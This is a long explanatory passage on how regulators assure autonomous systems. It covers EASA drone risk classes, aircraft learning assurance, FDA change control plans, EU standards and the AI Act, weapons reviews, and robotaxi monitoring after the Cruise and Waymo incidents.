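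The September 2025 version of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's (EASA) *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* sets a target for drones of fewer than one death on the ground per million flight hours. The target for mid-air collisions is fewer than one per 10 million flight hours where pilots are mostly responsible for keeping their aircraft apart, and fewer than one per billion where air traffic control separates them. The aim is for drones to pose no more risk to bystanders than crewed aircraft do.

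Suppose a company wants to deliver parcels over a suburb with a drone that is 2.5 metres across, flies at up to 30 m/s and travels out of its pilot's sight. The assessment then goes as follows:

1. The drone's size and speed, and a population density of up to 5,000 people per square kilometre, give a ground risk class of 6 on a scale from 1 to 10.
2. Most people below are indoors and the drone is too light to break through a roof, which takes off one point. A parachute that softens the impact takes off another, leaving a final class of 4. Each point stands for roughly a tenfold reduction in risk.
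3. The airspace has a risk class from a to d. The company's is b, where the drone is unlikely to meet a crewed aircraft but could do so. It needs some way to detect other aircraft, and at low altitude it can usually avoid them by descending quickly.
4. A table combines ground class 4 and air class b into a Specific Assurance and Integrity Level (SAIL) of III, on a scale from I to VI.

Small changes to the plan can greatly increase the scrutiny of the design.

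| Operation | Ground class | Air class | SAIL | Assurance of the drone's design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As planned | 4 | b | III | The authority may accept the designer's statement |
| Over an area with under 500 people per km² | 3 | b | II | The authority may accept the designer's statement |
| Without the parachute | 5 | b | IV | EASA verifies the design |
| In busier airspace | 4 | c | IV | EASA verifies the design |
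| Without credit for the parachute or for people being indoors | 6 | b | V | EASA issues a type certificate |

The company also has to consider where the drone could go if it flew away. At full speed, it would travel 5.4 kilometres in three minutes. The least demanding containment requirements are enough if the surrounding area averages fewer than 50,000 people per square kilometre and there is no outdoor crowd of more than 40,000 within a kilometre. A delivery route near a stadium might therefore be acceptable on most days but not during a match.

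#### What level III requires

SORA has 17 safety objectives, covering matters such as maintenance, crew training and bad weather. A measure's robustness is the lower of two grades, one for how well it reduces risk and one for how well the applicant has shown that it does. An excellent parachute backed by weak evidence therefore has only low robustness. At SAIL III, one objective needs high robustness, nine need medium, six need low and one needs no demonstration.

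For low assurance, the company declares that it meets the objective. For medium assurance, it normally gives the authority its evidence, though it may not have to if it follows a method EASA has published. For high assurance, the authority or a body it appoints checks the claim. At SAIL III, the objective that needs high robustness concerns operating procedures, so an official would look closely at what the crew does when the drone loses its satellite signal, but might accept the designer's word that the electronics are reliable.

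Flight tests can support several of the objectives. EASA asks for at least 30 hours without a failure at SAIL I, 300 at SAIL II and 3,000 at SAIL III. These figures come from the same formula as the road miles, so 3,000 hours without losing control shows, with 95% confidence, a rate below one loss per 1,000 hours. Ten drones flying five hours a day could fly these hours in two months. At SAIL IV the target is one loss per 10,000 hours, and demonstrating it would take the same drones about 20 months. EASA does not consider such testing feasible at SAIL IV or above.

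An operator can also earn a higher level through experience. The delivery company could start at SAIL II over sparsely populated areas, fly 3,000 hours without losing control, and then apply to fly over suburbs. It would have to keep every condition except population density the same, and show that flying over suburbs created no new hazards or that it had dealt with any that arose.

#### What the score leaves out

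One loss of control per 1,000 hours is a thousand times the permitted rate of deaths, so the operation meets its target only if fewer than one loss of control in a thousand kills someone. That proportion depends on the parachute, the shelter roofs provide and how many people are outside. During a street festival, the risk could rise at least tenfold without any change in the drone's reliability.

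The tables score the drone's size, speed and surroundings, but not how its software makes decisions. At SAIL II, EASA asks for an additional written justification if a drone has new or complex features that its designer has little experience with. But much of the design evidence concerns failures, which EASA defines as a component no longer functioning as intended. That definition fits a dead motor better than a vision network that mistakes a playground for an empty field. Long test flights might reveal such a mistake if they covered enough places where the network could make it.

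Some applicants think the requirements for the riskiest drones are too strict. In a 2024 consultation, several commenters questioned a limit of about one catastrophic failure in 100 million hours at SAIL VI. They called such thresholds arbitrary and too conservative compared with crewed aviation. EASA replied that the limits match SORA's safety targets.

### Learned components in crewed aircraft

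Engineers usually certify aircraft software by breaking requirements into smaller ones, tracing every part of the code to a requirement and testing the code. Under DO-178C, the main standard, they also measure how much of the code the tests have exercised (structural coverage), because code that no test reaches may contain an unintended function.

This method works poorly for learned software. Suppose a neural network finds the runway in camera images to help a pilot land. Its code consists mostly of instructions to multiply and add, repeated millions of times, so a single picture can exercise nearly every line. The engineers could report almost complete code coverage without showing the network a runway covered in snow. They also couldn't trace each learned number to a requirement.

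In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) accepted that breaking down requirements may not fully describe the behaviour of such systems. Its approach, like that of AMLAS, is to examine the data and the learning process as well as the finished model, including how the model performs on unfamiliar or disturbed inputs.

The learned component also has its own operational design domain, separate from the aircraft's. An airliner may be able to land in thick fog even though its runway-finding network works only in daylight with five kilometres of visibility. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) explains that the component's domain also guides the collection of training data. Engineers would need images from across the network's permitted range of light, weather and approach angles, and the aircraft would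 need a way to detect when it had left that range.

EASA sorts aviation AI into four levels. At Level 0, AI gathers or analyses information without any link to a decision. At Level 1 it assists people, and at Level 2 it can act automatically under human oversight. At Level 3 it operates with little or no human intervention in real time. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, EASA's proposed rules of November 2025 cover Levels 1 and 2, and a further proposal will follow for particular areas of aviation. EASA's June 2026 concept paper extends the technical guidance to Level 3 and to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. The proposed rules don't yet cover Level 3, which includes the aircraft most like a driverless taxi.

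The amount of evidence needed for approval should depend on how far people rely on the system. EASA gives the example of AI tools that aviation companies use in their own work. A tool may need no approval if an engineer independently checks everything it produces, but it should need approval if the engineer uses its results unchecked in safety work. This is sensible as long as the engineer actually checks the results. An engineer who has checked a thousand inspection schedules and found them all correct may only glance at the next one, and the company would then be relying on unchecked results from an unapproved tool.

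The US aviation regulator, the FAA, also plans to proceed step by step, starting with lower-risk uses and drawing on standards that industry is developing. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in use. A fixed network can go through a process like ordinary certification, with new methods for the learned part, but a network that changes in flight might no longer be the one the FAA approved. Neither regulator has a complete, settled route for approving a learned component whose mistake could destroy an airliner.

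### Approving a medical device's future changes

Medical software improves when its makers retrain it on data from new patients, but a significant change to a device can require a new application to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A company might therefore leave a known weakness unfixed for months to avoid the paperwork. In 2022 Congress gave the FDA explicit power to approve a predetermined change control plan, which sets out future changes and how the company will test them. If the company follows the plan, it can make those changes without applying again.

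Suppose a company sells software that finds 90% of the small growths called nodules in lung scans. It wants to retrain the software every year and make it work with two more brands of scanner. Under the FDA's guidance, the plan has three parts:

- A description of the planned changes, in this case the retraining and the two new scanners.
- A protocol for making and testing them. It covers where new data will come from, how the company will retrain the software, what results count as a pass, and how it will release the update and inform users.
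- An assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together, and of how the testing deals with those risks.

The changes have to keep the device within its intended use. The company couldn't use this plan to turn its nodule finder into a test for pneumonia, however well the new version performed.

The company and the FDA need to define the pass mark carefully. If the share of nodules found may drop by one percentage point from each version to the next, five updates could lower it from 90% to 85% without breaking the rule. Comparing every update with the version that the FDA originally examined would prevent this. The protocol should also specify how many scans the test needs from each scanner. If the software finds 36 of 40 nodules in scans from a new brand of scanner, it scores 90%, but its true detection rate could plausibly be as low as 76%.

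The FDA approves the test in advance, and the company runs it. Inspectors can examine the records later, but nobody outside the company has to check an update before doctors use it. This is reasonable when the changes are narrow and the right answers are available, as with scans that specialists have already labelled. Writing such a plan for a driverless taxi would be much harder, because retraining could change how it behaves in thousands of situations that the plan didn't mention.

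### Harmonised standards in the European Union

EU product laws usually state broad requirements and leave the technical detail to standards. A harmonised standard is one that a European standards body has written at the European Commission's request. Once the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, authorities must presume that a product that meets the standard also meets the legal requirements the standard covers (the "presumption of conformity").

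Suppose the law requires that a warehouse robot not run into people, and a harmonised standard requires it to stop before touching a test cylinder the size of a human leg. A manufacturer whose robot passes doesn't have to justify the test. An authority can still act against the robot, but it has to show that the robot is dangerous or the standard is inadequate. A manufacturer that doesn't follow the standard can still sell the robot legally, but it has to justify its own method.

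This presumption resembles the one in English courts that computers operate correctly, since both shift the burden onto whoever doubts the machine. But the robot's manufacturer first has to meet a published standard, whereas the Post Office didn't have to produce any evidence about Horizon. The manufacturer's presumption also covers only what the standard covers. If the standard's test uses only standing adults, the presumption doesn't support a claim that the robot will stop for someone lying on the floor to repair a shelf.

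The EU's new Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, requires a notified body to take part in assessing any safety component that uses machine learning and can change its own behaviour. A notified body is an independent assessor designated by a member state. The requirement applies even if the manufacturer has followed a harmonised standard. A conventional laser scanner that stops a robot can therefore be easier to bring to market than a learned system that does the same job.

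#### High-risk AI and its new dates

The EU's AI Act uses the same presumption for high-risk AI systems, which include safety components in some regulated products and systems that help decide who gets a job or a loan. *Trustworthiness Assurance Assessment for High-Risk AI-Based Systems* (Stettinger, Weissensteiner and Khastgir, 2024) describes how this would work under the draft Act. Products already subject to safety law would go through their existing approval procedures, while most providers of other systems would assess their own. The final Act broadly kept this arrangement. A company that assesses its own system can therefore gain a presumption in its favour, so the quality of the standard matters a great deal.

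Good standards for such varied systems will be hard to write. Stettinger and colleagues suggest borrowing the operational design domain from automated driving and restricting each system's use to its own domain. This could prevent a company from selling hospitals a recruitment system that it had tested only on applications for office jobs.

Delays to the standards were one of the main reasons for postponing the rules. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 moved the duties for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It moved those for high-risk AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). A provider can follow a draft standard in the meantime, and the work may be useful, but a draft creates no presumption of conformity.

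Aviation and road vehicles mostly stay under their own laws, which have to take the AI Act's requirements into account. This is why EASA presents its proposed rules on AI trustworthiness as a response to the Act.

### Weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Reviewers ask whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether a commander can direct it at a military target. For an autonomous weapon, the answer to the last question depends heavily on test results.

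The treaty doesn't prescribe any tests or pass marks, and states don't have to publish their reviews. The government that wants the weapon also decides whether it is lawful. Its lawyers may do this conscientiously, but outsiders usually have no way to check.

The United States has not joined the Protocol but reviews its weapons as a matter of policy. The 2023 version of the Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 also requires rigorous verification and validation, and realistic testing against opponents who adapt. Senior officials must approve many autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the armed forces use them. Exceptions include some human-supervised systems that defend ships and bases against incoming missiles. The weapons must allow people to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the directive does not require a person to approve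 each attack.

#### Who accepts the risk in the Royal Navy

In *Autonomy is the answer, what was the question again?*, Spayne, Lacey and colleagues explain how the Royal Navy divides responsibility for conventional equipment. Engineers show that a machine is safe to operate, and training organisations show that people can operate it safely. "Duty holders", whose roles Britain set up after the Nimrod Review, decide whether to accept the remaining risk. A ship's commanding officer can accept minor risks, but serious ones go to more senior officers.

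An autonomous weapon doesn't fit this division, because it makes choices that a trained person used to make. Organisations that train sailors have little expertise in checking training data, and the engineers' usual software ratings don't cover unpredictable decisions. Spayne and colleagues therefore propose a third finding, that the system is "safe to operate itself safely". A new system would receive only interim accreditation for a specific environment. It would get full accreditation after extensive use with consistently safe results, and could lose it at any time.

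The proposal is still a hypothetical model. Awkwardly, the Navy would gather much of the evidence for full accreditation by using the weapon, possibly in combat, where it is hard to establish afterwards what every target was. The researchers also want the Navy to ask early on whether the system needs to be autonomous, and they expect that some systems will never qualify. Asking this seems useful, since most of the defence and industry staff in their 20 interviews confused automated systems with autonomous ones.

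#### What a commander needs to know

Suppose a weapon searches an area for tanks and attacks any it finds. In tests it recognised 98% of tanks and mistook 1% of civilian trucks for tanks. The table shows the expected results if a commander uses it in two places and it examines every vehicle once.

| Place | Tanks | Civilian trucks | Expected attacks on tanks | Expected attacks on trucks | Share of attacks that hit trucks |
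|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battlefield | 20 | 20 | 19.6 | 0.2 | 1% |
| Main road | 2 | 400 | 1.96 | 4 | 67% |

The weapon is equally accurate in both places, but on the main road two-thirds of its attacks would hit civilians. A legal review could properly approve it for the battlefield, and a commander who knew only that it was "98% accurate" might then use it on the road.

The commander therefore needs the rates for both kinds of mistake, the conditions in which they were measured, and a recent estimate of who and what is in the area. A 1% error rate with trucks in a desert is weak evidence of how often the weapon will err with tractors in a muddy village, or against an enemy who disguises tanks as lorries. The commander should also know how long the weapon will keep searching, whether anyone can call it off, and whether its software has changed since the tests. Without this information,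 the commander has little basis for deciding that the attack would be lawful.

#### Reliable performance or human judgement

Some governments and lawyers think reliable performance can be enough. The law of war places duties on people, not on weapons, and a commander can fulfil them by choosing a weapon whose behaviour is well understood. Commanders already fire missiles that home in on a target after launch. If a machine makes fewer mistakes than frightened and exhausted soldiers, requiring a soldier to approve each shot could lead to more civilian deaths.

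Others believe that the law requires a human judgement in each attack. Additional Protocol I requires "those who plan or decide upon" an attack to cancel it if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. That balance can change within minutes, for example if a bridge loses its military value. Engineers can use labelled photographs to test whether a machine can tell tanks from trucks, but nobody has a set of correct answers for testing whether it can judge what is "excessive". The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of war, has called since 2021 for a ban on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people.

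Much of the disagreement depends on what counts as one attack. If a commander sends the weapon over two square kilometres of battlefield for 20 minutes, having just checked that no civilians are there, the commander's judgement covers every strike. But a commander who sends it over a province for two weeks can't have judged circumstances that arose after launch. Tight limits on time, area and type of target could therefore satisfy many people on both sides. Without them, the question of proportionality remains open, however reliable the weapon proves in testing.

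On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva gave experts two years to draft rules on autonomous weapons, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (November 2026). The conference did not decide whether the rules will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

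### What each field accepts as enough

| Field | What is enough | Who decides | What this can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone at SAIL III | Evidence or declarations for 16 safety objectives, plus containment and collision avoidance | The national aviation authority | Bad decisions by software that hasn't failed |
| Learned component in a crewed aircraft | Not settled; proposals cover data, performance and the component's own operating conditions | EASA or the FAA | Conditions missing from the data |
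| US medical software with a change plan | Evidence for the current version and an approved test for later ones | The FDA at first, then the company within the plan | Poor results for a small group of patients or type of scanner |
| EU machinery | Compliance with legal requirements, which a harmonised standard can help to show | The manufacturer, with a notified body for self-changing safety components | Hazards that the standard leaves out |
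| Weapon | A finding that lawful use is possible, then a lawful decision to use it | The state, then the commander | Errors that only an outsider would look for |

Drone regulators can grade their demands so finely partly because they concentrate on a few measurable harms and can use population maps to estimate how many people are exposed. A road authority could partly adopt this approach by requiring less evidence for a shuttle that never exceeds 10 mph on a closed campus than for a taxi that drives downtown at 40 mph. It could then let the shuttle's operator use busier streets after building a good record. The authority would still need to examine how the shuttle makes decisions, because driving slowly makes a collision less severe but doesn't improve the software's ability to recognise people.

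## Keeping the assurance valid after deployment

A safety case that is sound when an authority accepts it can be wrong six months later because the software has changed. Waymo's school bus recall covered software releases from 20 August 2025 up to the release of 5 November, according to *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*, which suggests that an update introduced the fault. The surroundings can change too. Waymo vehicles stopped in the road when a power cut turned off San Francisco's traffic signals in December 2025, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Sometimes an assumption was wrong from the start, but nobody finds out until a taxi encounters a situation that exposes the error, such as a flood.

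### Indicators tied to claims

A safety performance indicator is most useful when it belongs to a particular claim, because a bad reading then shows which part of the argument has failed. The example fleet's owner could monitor its night-time pedestrian argument like this:

| Claim or assumption | What the company measures | What reopens the case |
|---|---|---|
| The taxis miss fewer than one pedestrian in 10,000 at 40 metres | Pedestrians not detected by 40 metres | Ten or more in a month |
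| The test encounters resemble those in the city | Share of encounters on unlit streets, which was 1% in the tests | A share above 2% |
| The brakes deliver at least 4 m/s² on dry roads and 3 m/s² on wet ones | Deceleration whenever a taxi brakes fully | Any stop below those figures |

The first threshold comes from the Poisson distribution. Suppose the taxis pass 50,000 pedestrians a month at night. At the highest permitted miss rate, they would miss an average of five a month, and chance alone would produce ten or more misses in about 3% of months. If an update tripled that rate, the count would reach ten in 93% of months. A doubling would be harder to detect because the count would reach ten in only 54% of months.

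The company can't count these misses using the perception network alone, because a pedestrian the network never detects leaves no entry in its records. Someone has to compare the network's output with data from a separate laser scanner, or watch a sample of the recordings.

When an indicator crosses its threshold, a named person should have to show that the claim still holds, change the system, or narrow the operational design domain (ODD). Waymo describes two such decisions in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Its Field Safety Committee reviewed incidents and restricted freeway driving, and its Safety Board later decided on a recall.

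Reports from outsiders can reveal problems that the company didn't think to measure. Besides the reports that companies must file, California now has a form that police officers can use when a driverless vehicle breaks a traffic rule. The company has 72 hours to send the completed form to the Department of Motor Vehicles, or 24 hours if the officer saw a clear danger of injury. Texas lets the public complain directly to its motor vehicle department, according to ABC13 Houston's *New state law aims to create safety guidelines for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

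### Expanding the ODD in stages

A company that wants to serve a new district can send a few taxis first, to limit the harm if its safety argument doesn't hold there. Suppose the taxis have ten injury crashes per million miles there, ten times the human rate. Ten taxis would drive about 83,000 miles in two months and have 0.8 injury crashes on average. The full fleet of 200 would have about 17 in the same period.

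But the ten taxis would also have a 43% chance of no injury crashes, so a clean trial is poor evidence that the company can safely deploy the rest. The company needs to track warning signs that occur more often than injury crashes, such as hard braking. If its taxis brake hard once every 2,000 miles on their usual streets, it should expect about 42 such events in the trial. If it counts 80, it would have good reason to stay at ten taxis until engineers understand the cause.

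### A new release every two months

If the example fleet's owner releases new software every two months, each version covers about 1.7 million miles. A version only as safe as human drivers would average 1.7 injury crashes over that distance, and would have about a 19% chance of having none. So even a record with no injury crashes can't show, at 95% confidence, that a version is safer than human drivers. That would take 3 million miles without an injury crash, and the owner would replace the version before it drove that far.

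Crash counts are also slow to reveal a bad update. Suppose the taxis normally have 0.4 injury crashes per million miles, and the company investigates any version that has three injury crashes before the next release replaces it. The company would investigate 3% of versions that are as safe as usual, but only half of those with four times the usual crash rate.

Combining the crash records of successive software versions can hide a version that is less safe than the others. Four injury crashes in a year would be few enough to claim that the fleet is safer than human drivers. Suppose the first five versions average 0.2 injury crashes per million miles and the sixth averages 1.4. The expected total for the year is still four, although the sixth version, now on the road, is worse than a human driver. Releasing software once a year would give each version a longer record, but it would also leave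 known faults unfixed for months.

### Carrying evidence from one version to the next

The company therefore has to show that evidence about the old version still applies to the new one. Many standards give little guidance on this. *Rethinking Certification for Higher Trust and Ethical Safeguarding of Autonomous Systems* (Kusnirakova and Buhnova, 2023) found that only seven of the standards it reviewed covered updates to a certified system without requiring full recertification. These typically call for the developer to document the changes, test thoroughly and monitor the vehicle on the road, as UL 4600 does. The others left it unclear whether a certificate stays valid after even a small update, such as one that enables a car to recognise a new traffic sign.

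In change-impact analysis, engineers use the structure of the safety case to trace which claims and evidence depend on each changed component. If the new version changes only the braking rule, the 30,000 night-time encounters still support the claim about detecting pedestrians, but the engineers have to redo the proof and the braking tests. If they retrain the perception network, they can't rely on the old encounter results, or on any track test in which the taxi had to detect the dummy itself. The effects of retraining are hard to limit, because training a network to recognize flooded roads might also change how well it detects cyclists at dusk.

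In regression testing, engineers run the old tests again on the new version, including a test for every fault they have fixed. This catches faults that come back, but a fix can pass every recorded case and fail in a new one. The NTSB, the US accident investigator, is examining incidents involving Waymo vehicles and school buses in Austin on 12 and 14 January 2026, about two months after Waymo finished updating its software to deal with school buses.

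#### A bound on changed behaviour

Engineers can also limit how much worse the new version could be. It can have extra crashes only where it behaves differently from the old one, so:

new crash rate ≤ old crash rate + d·q

Here d is the number of times per mile that the two versions behave differently, and q is the probability that the new version has an injury crash when they do.

Suppose the engineers replay 3 million logged miles through both versions and find 300 places where the versions choose noticeably different actions, or 100 per million miles. They simulate ten variations of each, and the new version has no injury crash in any of the 3,000 runs. With 95% confidence, q, the chance of an injury crash at such a place, is then below one in 1,000, so the update adds at most 0.1 injury crashes per million miles. If the old version's rate was 0.4, the new version's is at most 0.5, which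 is half the human rate. An update that changed behaviour a tenth as often would add at most 0.01 after the same number of runs, which is a good reason to keep updates small.

The calculation assumes that the simulator is credible, that the variations are independent and representative, and that future driving will resemble the logs. The last assumption is the weakest, because the logs contain only situations the old version encountered, and a new version that pulls out more aggressively will encounter others. An authority could still approve the method in advance, much as US medical regulators approve change control plans, and fully review any update for which the bound is too high.

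### The Cruise collision

In October 2023, a Cruise taxi hit a pedestrian and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, after which it makes sense to clear the lane, so the taxi moved again and dragged her.

The claim that the taxi would make itself safe after a crash proved false. Pulling over is safe only if nobody is under the car, and the software could not reliably detect whether anyone was.

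A second claim, that Cruise would tell the authorities what they needed to know, failed soon afterwards. The DMV said it learned of the dragging from another agency. The DMV suspended Cruise 22 days after the collision. According to the California State Assembly, it did so after allegations that Cruise had paused the video of the crash before the dragging began.

The second failure was probably harder to repair. Engineers can rewrite a rule about pulling over, but the DMV now had to wonder what else Cruise had left out. An authority depends on the company for most of the evidence in the safety case. Cruise never regained its permit to operate without a driver.

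Before the collision, too, the rules allowed the DMV only to suspend or revoke a permit. After Cruise taxis blocked emergency crews and one collided with a fire engine in August 2023, the DMV instead negotiated a voluntary 50% cut in the fleet.

### The San Antonio flood

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo taxi in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. According to the *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that Waymo submitted to NHTSA, the taxi detected water it might not be able to cross, slowed down and kept going. Texas Public Radio (2026) reported that the flood swept it into Salado Creek.

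The taxi's perception had worked, but the claim that it would respond properly to what it detected had failed. The fault became obvious when a car was lost in a creek, but there had been earlier signs. Another Waymo taxi had become stranded in floodwater in San Antonio earlier that month, and Government Technology mentions taxis stuck with passengers on board in Phoenix, including during a storm the previous September. Waymo might have found the fault months sooner if it had been required to reopen the case whenever water stranded a taxi.

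Waymo restricted operations the day the car was lost, decided four days later to recall 3,791 vehicles, and reported the recall to NHTSA on 6 May. The interim remedy used weather controls and map changes to keep the taxis away from fast roads that were likely to flood. This narrowed the ODD but did not correct the taxis' response to water. NHTSA told Waymo to file an amended report describing the final remedy, which was still in development.

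Problems soon recurred despite the interim remedy. On 20 May a storm flooded streets in Atlanta before the National Weather Service had issued a flash flood advisory, Waymo told the Atlanta newspaper AJC (2026). One taxi had to be recovered, and a passenger who worked for the newspaper got stuck three times on one journey. Waymo said that official alerts were only one of its inputs, but it didn't answer when AJC asked how a taxi would deal with a burst water main, which a limit based on weather wouldn't cover. Waymo halted service in five cities over the flood risk (Transport Topics, *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*), and regulators said they were monitoring the situation (Tolomia, 2026, *Waymo is halting all U.S. freeway rides and pausing Atlanta service*).

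### Machines that check their own fitness

A vehicle that can detect when its safety case no longer applies can respond faster than a committee. In *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems*, Fisher, Collins and colleagues (2018) propose giving the vehicle two models. The self model describes the system's parts and how each should behave, and the safety model contains the limits and assumptions from the safety case. The system compares what is happening with both models and acts if it has left the conditions of its certification or is about to leave them.

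In one example, a sensor should send an update 20 times a second. If the rate drops to ten, the system treats the sensor as faulty and can then alert a person, change its plans or rely on other sensors. A taxi could check its brakes in a similar way. If it measured a deceleration of only 3 m/s² on a wet road, it could lower its top speed to 29 mph, the highest speed from which it can stop within 40 metres.

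However, a faulty system may misjudge its own condition. Fisher and colleagues accept that a sensor sending wrong data at the right rate is harder to catch, though the system might detect the problem if the data don't have the expected form. The recent failures show that the value of rule-checking depends on what the machine gets wrong. The San Antonio taxi had detected the water, so a safety model with the rule "never enter water you may not be able to cross" could have stopped it. The Cruise taxi had misread the collision, so the same rule-checking would have started from the wrong facts.

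Comparing vehicles can catch some of these errors. If one taxi detects pedestrians at 55 metres on a street where the other 199 detect them at 70, its cameras are probably misaligned, even if its own checks find nothing wrong. The comparison won't reveal a fault that all 200 share.

It therefore makes sense to let a taxi restrict itself but not to let it lift a restriction that someone else has imposed. Fisher and colleagues likewise don't expect a system to recertify itself. Overcautious taxis can still cause trouble, especially if a whole fleet stops at once during a power cut, so the company also has to test what they do when they decide they are unfit to continue.

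### Who can stop the fleet, and how fast

The example fleet drives about 27,000 miles a day. Suppose a bad update causes an injury crash every 50,000 miles. If someone stops the fleet after a day, the expected number of injury crashes is about 0.5. After six days it is about three, and after 22 days, the time between the Cruise collision and the suspension, it is about 12. A false alarm does much less harm. If the company grounds a good fleet for a week and human drivers cover the same miles, they will have only about 0.1 more injury crashes than the taxis would have had. Passengers will be annoyed and the company will lose money, but on these figures it is still better to stop first and investigate afterwards.

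The staff on duty should be able to stop one taxi, or all the taxis in an area, within minutes and without asking a manager. Emergency services need a similar power because they may know about a fire or a burst main before the company does. California lets them tell a company to keep its vehicles out of an area. A company safety committee should be able to restrict the whole fleet the same day, as Waymo did after the flood.

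The authority needs its own power because a company may stop too late or start again too soon. On 18 May 2026, for example, seven Waymo taxis drove between cones into closed freeway lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo restricted freeway driving the next day, began updating the software in June and began resuming freeway service on 25 June. On 5 November, three taxis entered another construction closure, and the next day one appeared to try to get past a police traffic break.

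The California DMV banned Waymo's driverless vehicles from the state's freeways on 11 November (KQED, *'Hazard to Public Safety'*). Waymo said the construction zone incidents had caused no collisions or injuries, and it also restricted freeway driving in its other markets (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). By the end of the month, it had recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles over problems with closed freeway lanes and police hand signals (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026).

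The DMV could act within six days partly because rules adopted in April had given it more choices. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* lists limits on fleet size, location, speed and weather among these choices. The DMV can now ban only freeway driving, for example, instead of having to shut down a whole service or do nothing. Federal action has been slower. NHTSA began examining Waymo's behaviour around school buses in October 2025, and Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that the agency was asking more than a year later whether the fix had worked.

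A temporary restriction should need only credible evidence of a serious danger. Permanent withdrawal can wait until there has been a fuller investigation and the company has had a chance to reply. To lift a restriction, the company should have to show that the claim that failed now holds. The DMV has said its freeway ban will last until Waymo demonstrates effective corrective action. A few weeks without an incursion would be weak evidence, since more than four months passed between the return to freeways in June and the incursions in November. The DMV could learn more by laying out closed lanes on a test track, in arrangements Waymo hasn't seen, and checking whether the taxis stay out.

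## When a user or operator may rely on the system

While a vehicle is authorised, its users have to decide how much attention to give it. Before lawmakers decide what to expect of those users, they need to know how people behave around machines that usually work.

### How people rely in practice

In *Trust in Automation* (2004), the engineering psychologists John Lee and Katrina See call trust calibrated when it matches what a system can do. Trusting a system beyond its abilities (overtrust) leads people to misuse it, and trusting it too little (distrust) leads them to switch it off when it would have helped. Calibrated trust also varies with conditions. A driver might rightly trust a lane-keeping system on a clear motorway but not in roadworks where the old lane markings are still visible.

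It is difficult for users to calibrate their trust because each person sees so few failures. Suppose a driver-assistance system fails to brake for one stopped vehicle in 100, and each driver comes up behind 20 stopped vehicles a year. About 82% of drivers will get through the year without seeing a failure, and may reasonably feel that the system always works. But if 100,000 people use it, it will fail about 20,000 times a year.

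People can also show automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine indicates without looking for evidence against it, or despite having seen such evidence.

#### The evacuation robot

In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016), Robinette, Li and colleagues staged a fire to test whether people would follow a robot that had just performed badly. A robot with "Emergency Guide Robot" written on its side led each volunteer to a conference room to fill in a survey and read an article. It guided half of the 26 people in the main experiment poorly. A hidden researcher controlled the robot, which sometimes went into the wrong room and circled twice before finding the right one (Georgia Tech Research Institute, *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?*, 2016).

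The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, the robot was pointing to an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked doorway they had entered through. All 26 followed it, including the 13 who had seen it get lost a few minutes earlier. Although 13 is a small sample, the result implies, at 95% confidence, that at least 79% of similar people would do the same.

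The team tried more obvious failures on another 16 people. An experimenter told some that the robot had broken down, and for others the robot pointed to a dark room with furniture blocking the way. R&D World's *Would You Trust a Robot in a Burning Building?* (2016) reports that, of all 42 volunteers, 37 followed the robot, two waited beside it and three left by the marked exit. So 11 of the 16 still did what the robot indicated.

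Following the robot may have been reasonable, since a machine built for emergencies might have had information about where the fire was. Most of the volunteers were also students, who may have assumed that the university wouldn't put them in danger. *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (Wagner, 2021) reports a later virtual experiment in which people were much more sceptical. When a robot offered to lead them to an exit, 75% followed it if it had made no mistakes, and 60% if it had. If a crowd was running the other way, those figures fell to 45% and under 12%.

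Wagner, who also worked on the original experiment, warns that people who know they are in a simulation may not react as they would in danger. Neither experiment can therefore give a reliable figure for a real fire. Devitt argues that a single error can destroy people's trust in AI, and the virtual experiment partly supports this. However, the experiment in the smoke-filled hallway suggests that people under pressure may disregard errors they have just seen.

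#### Drivers who have to supervise

*Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2025) studied 29 people who drove a Volvo for four weeks. The car could steer and control its speed, but the driver had to keep watching the road. In two of the three groups, drivers using the system were more likely to do something distracting or take both hands off the wheel in the last two weeks than in the first two. The third group did so often from the start. Drivers were distracted for 30% of the time they used the system, according to The Star's *Drivers more likely to be distracted while using partial automation tech* (2024).

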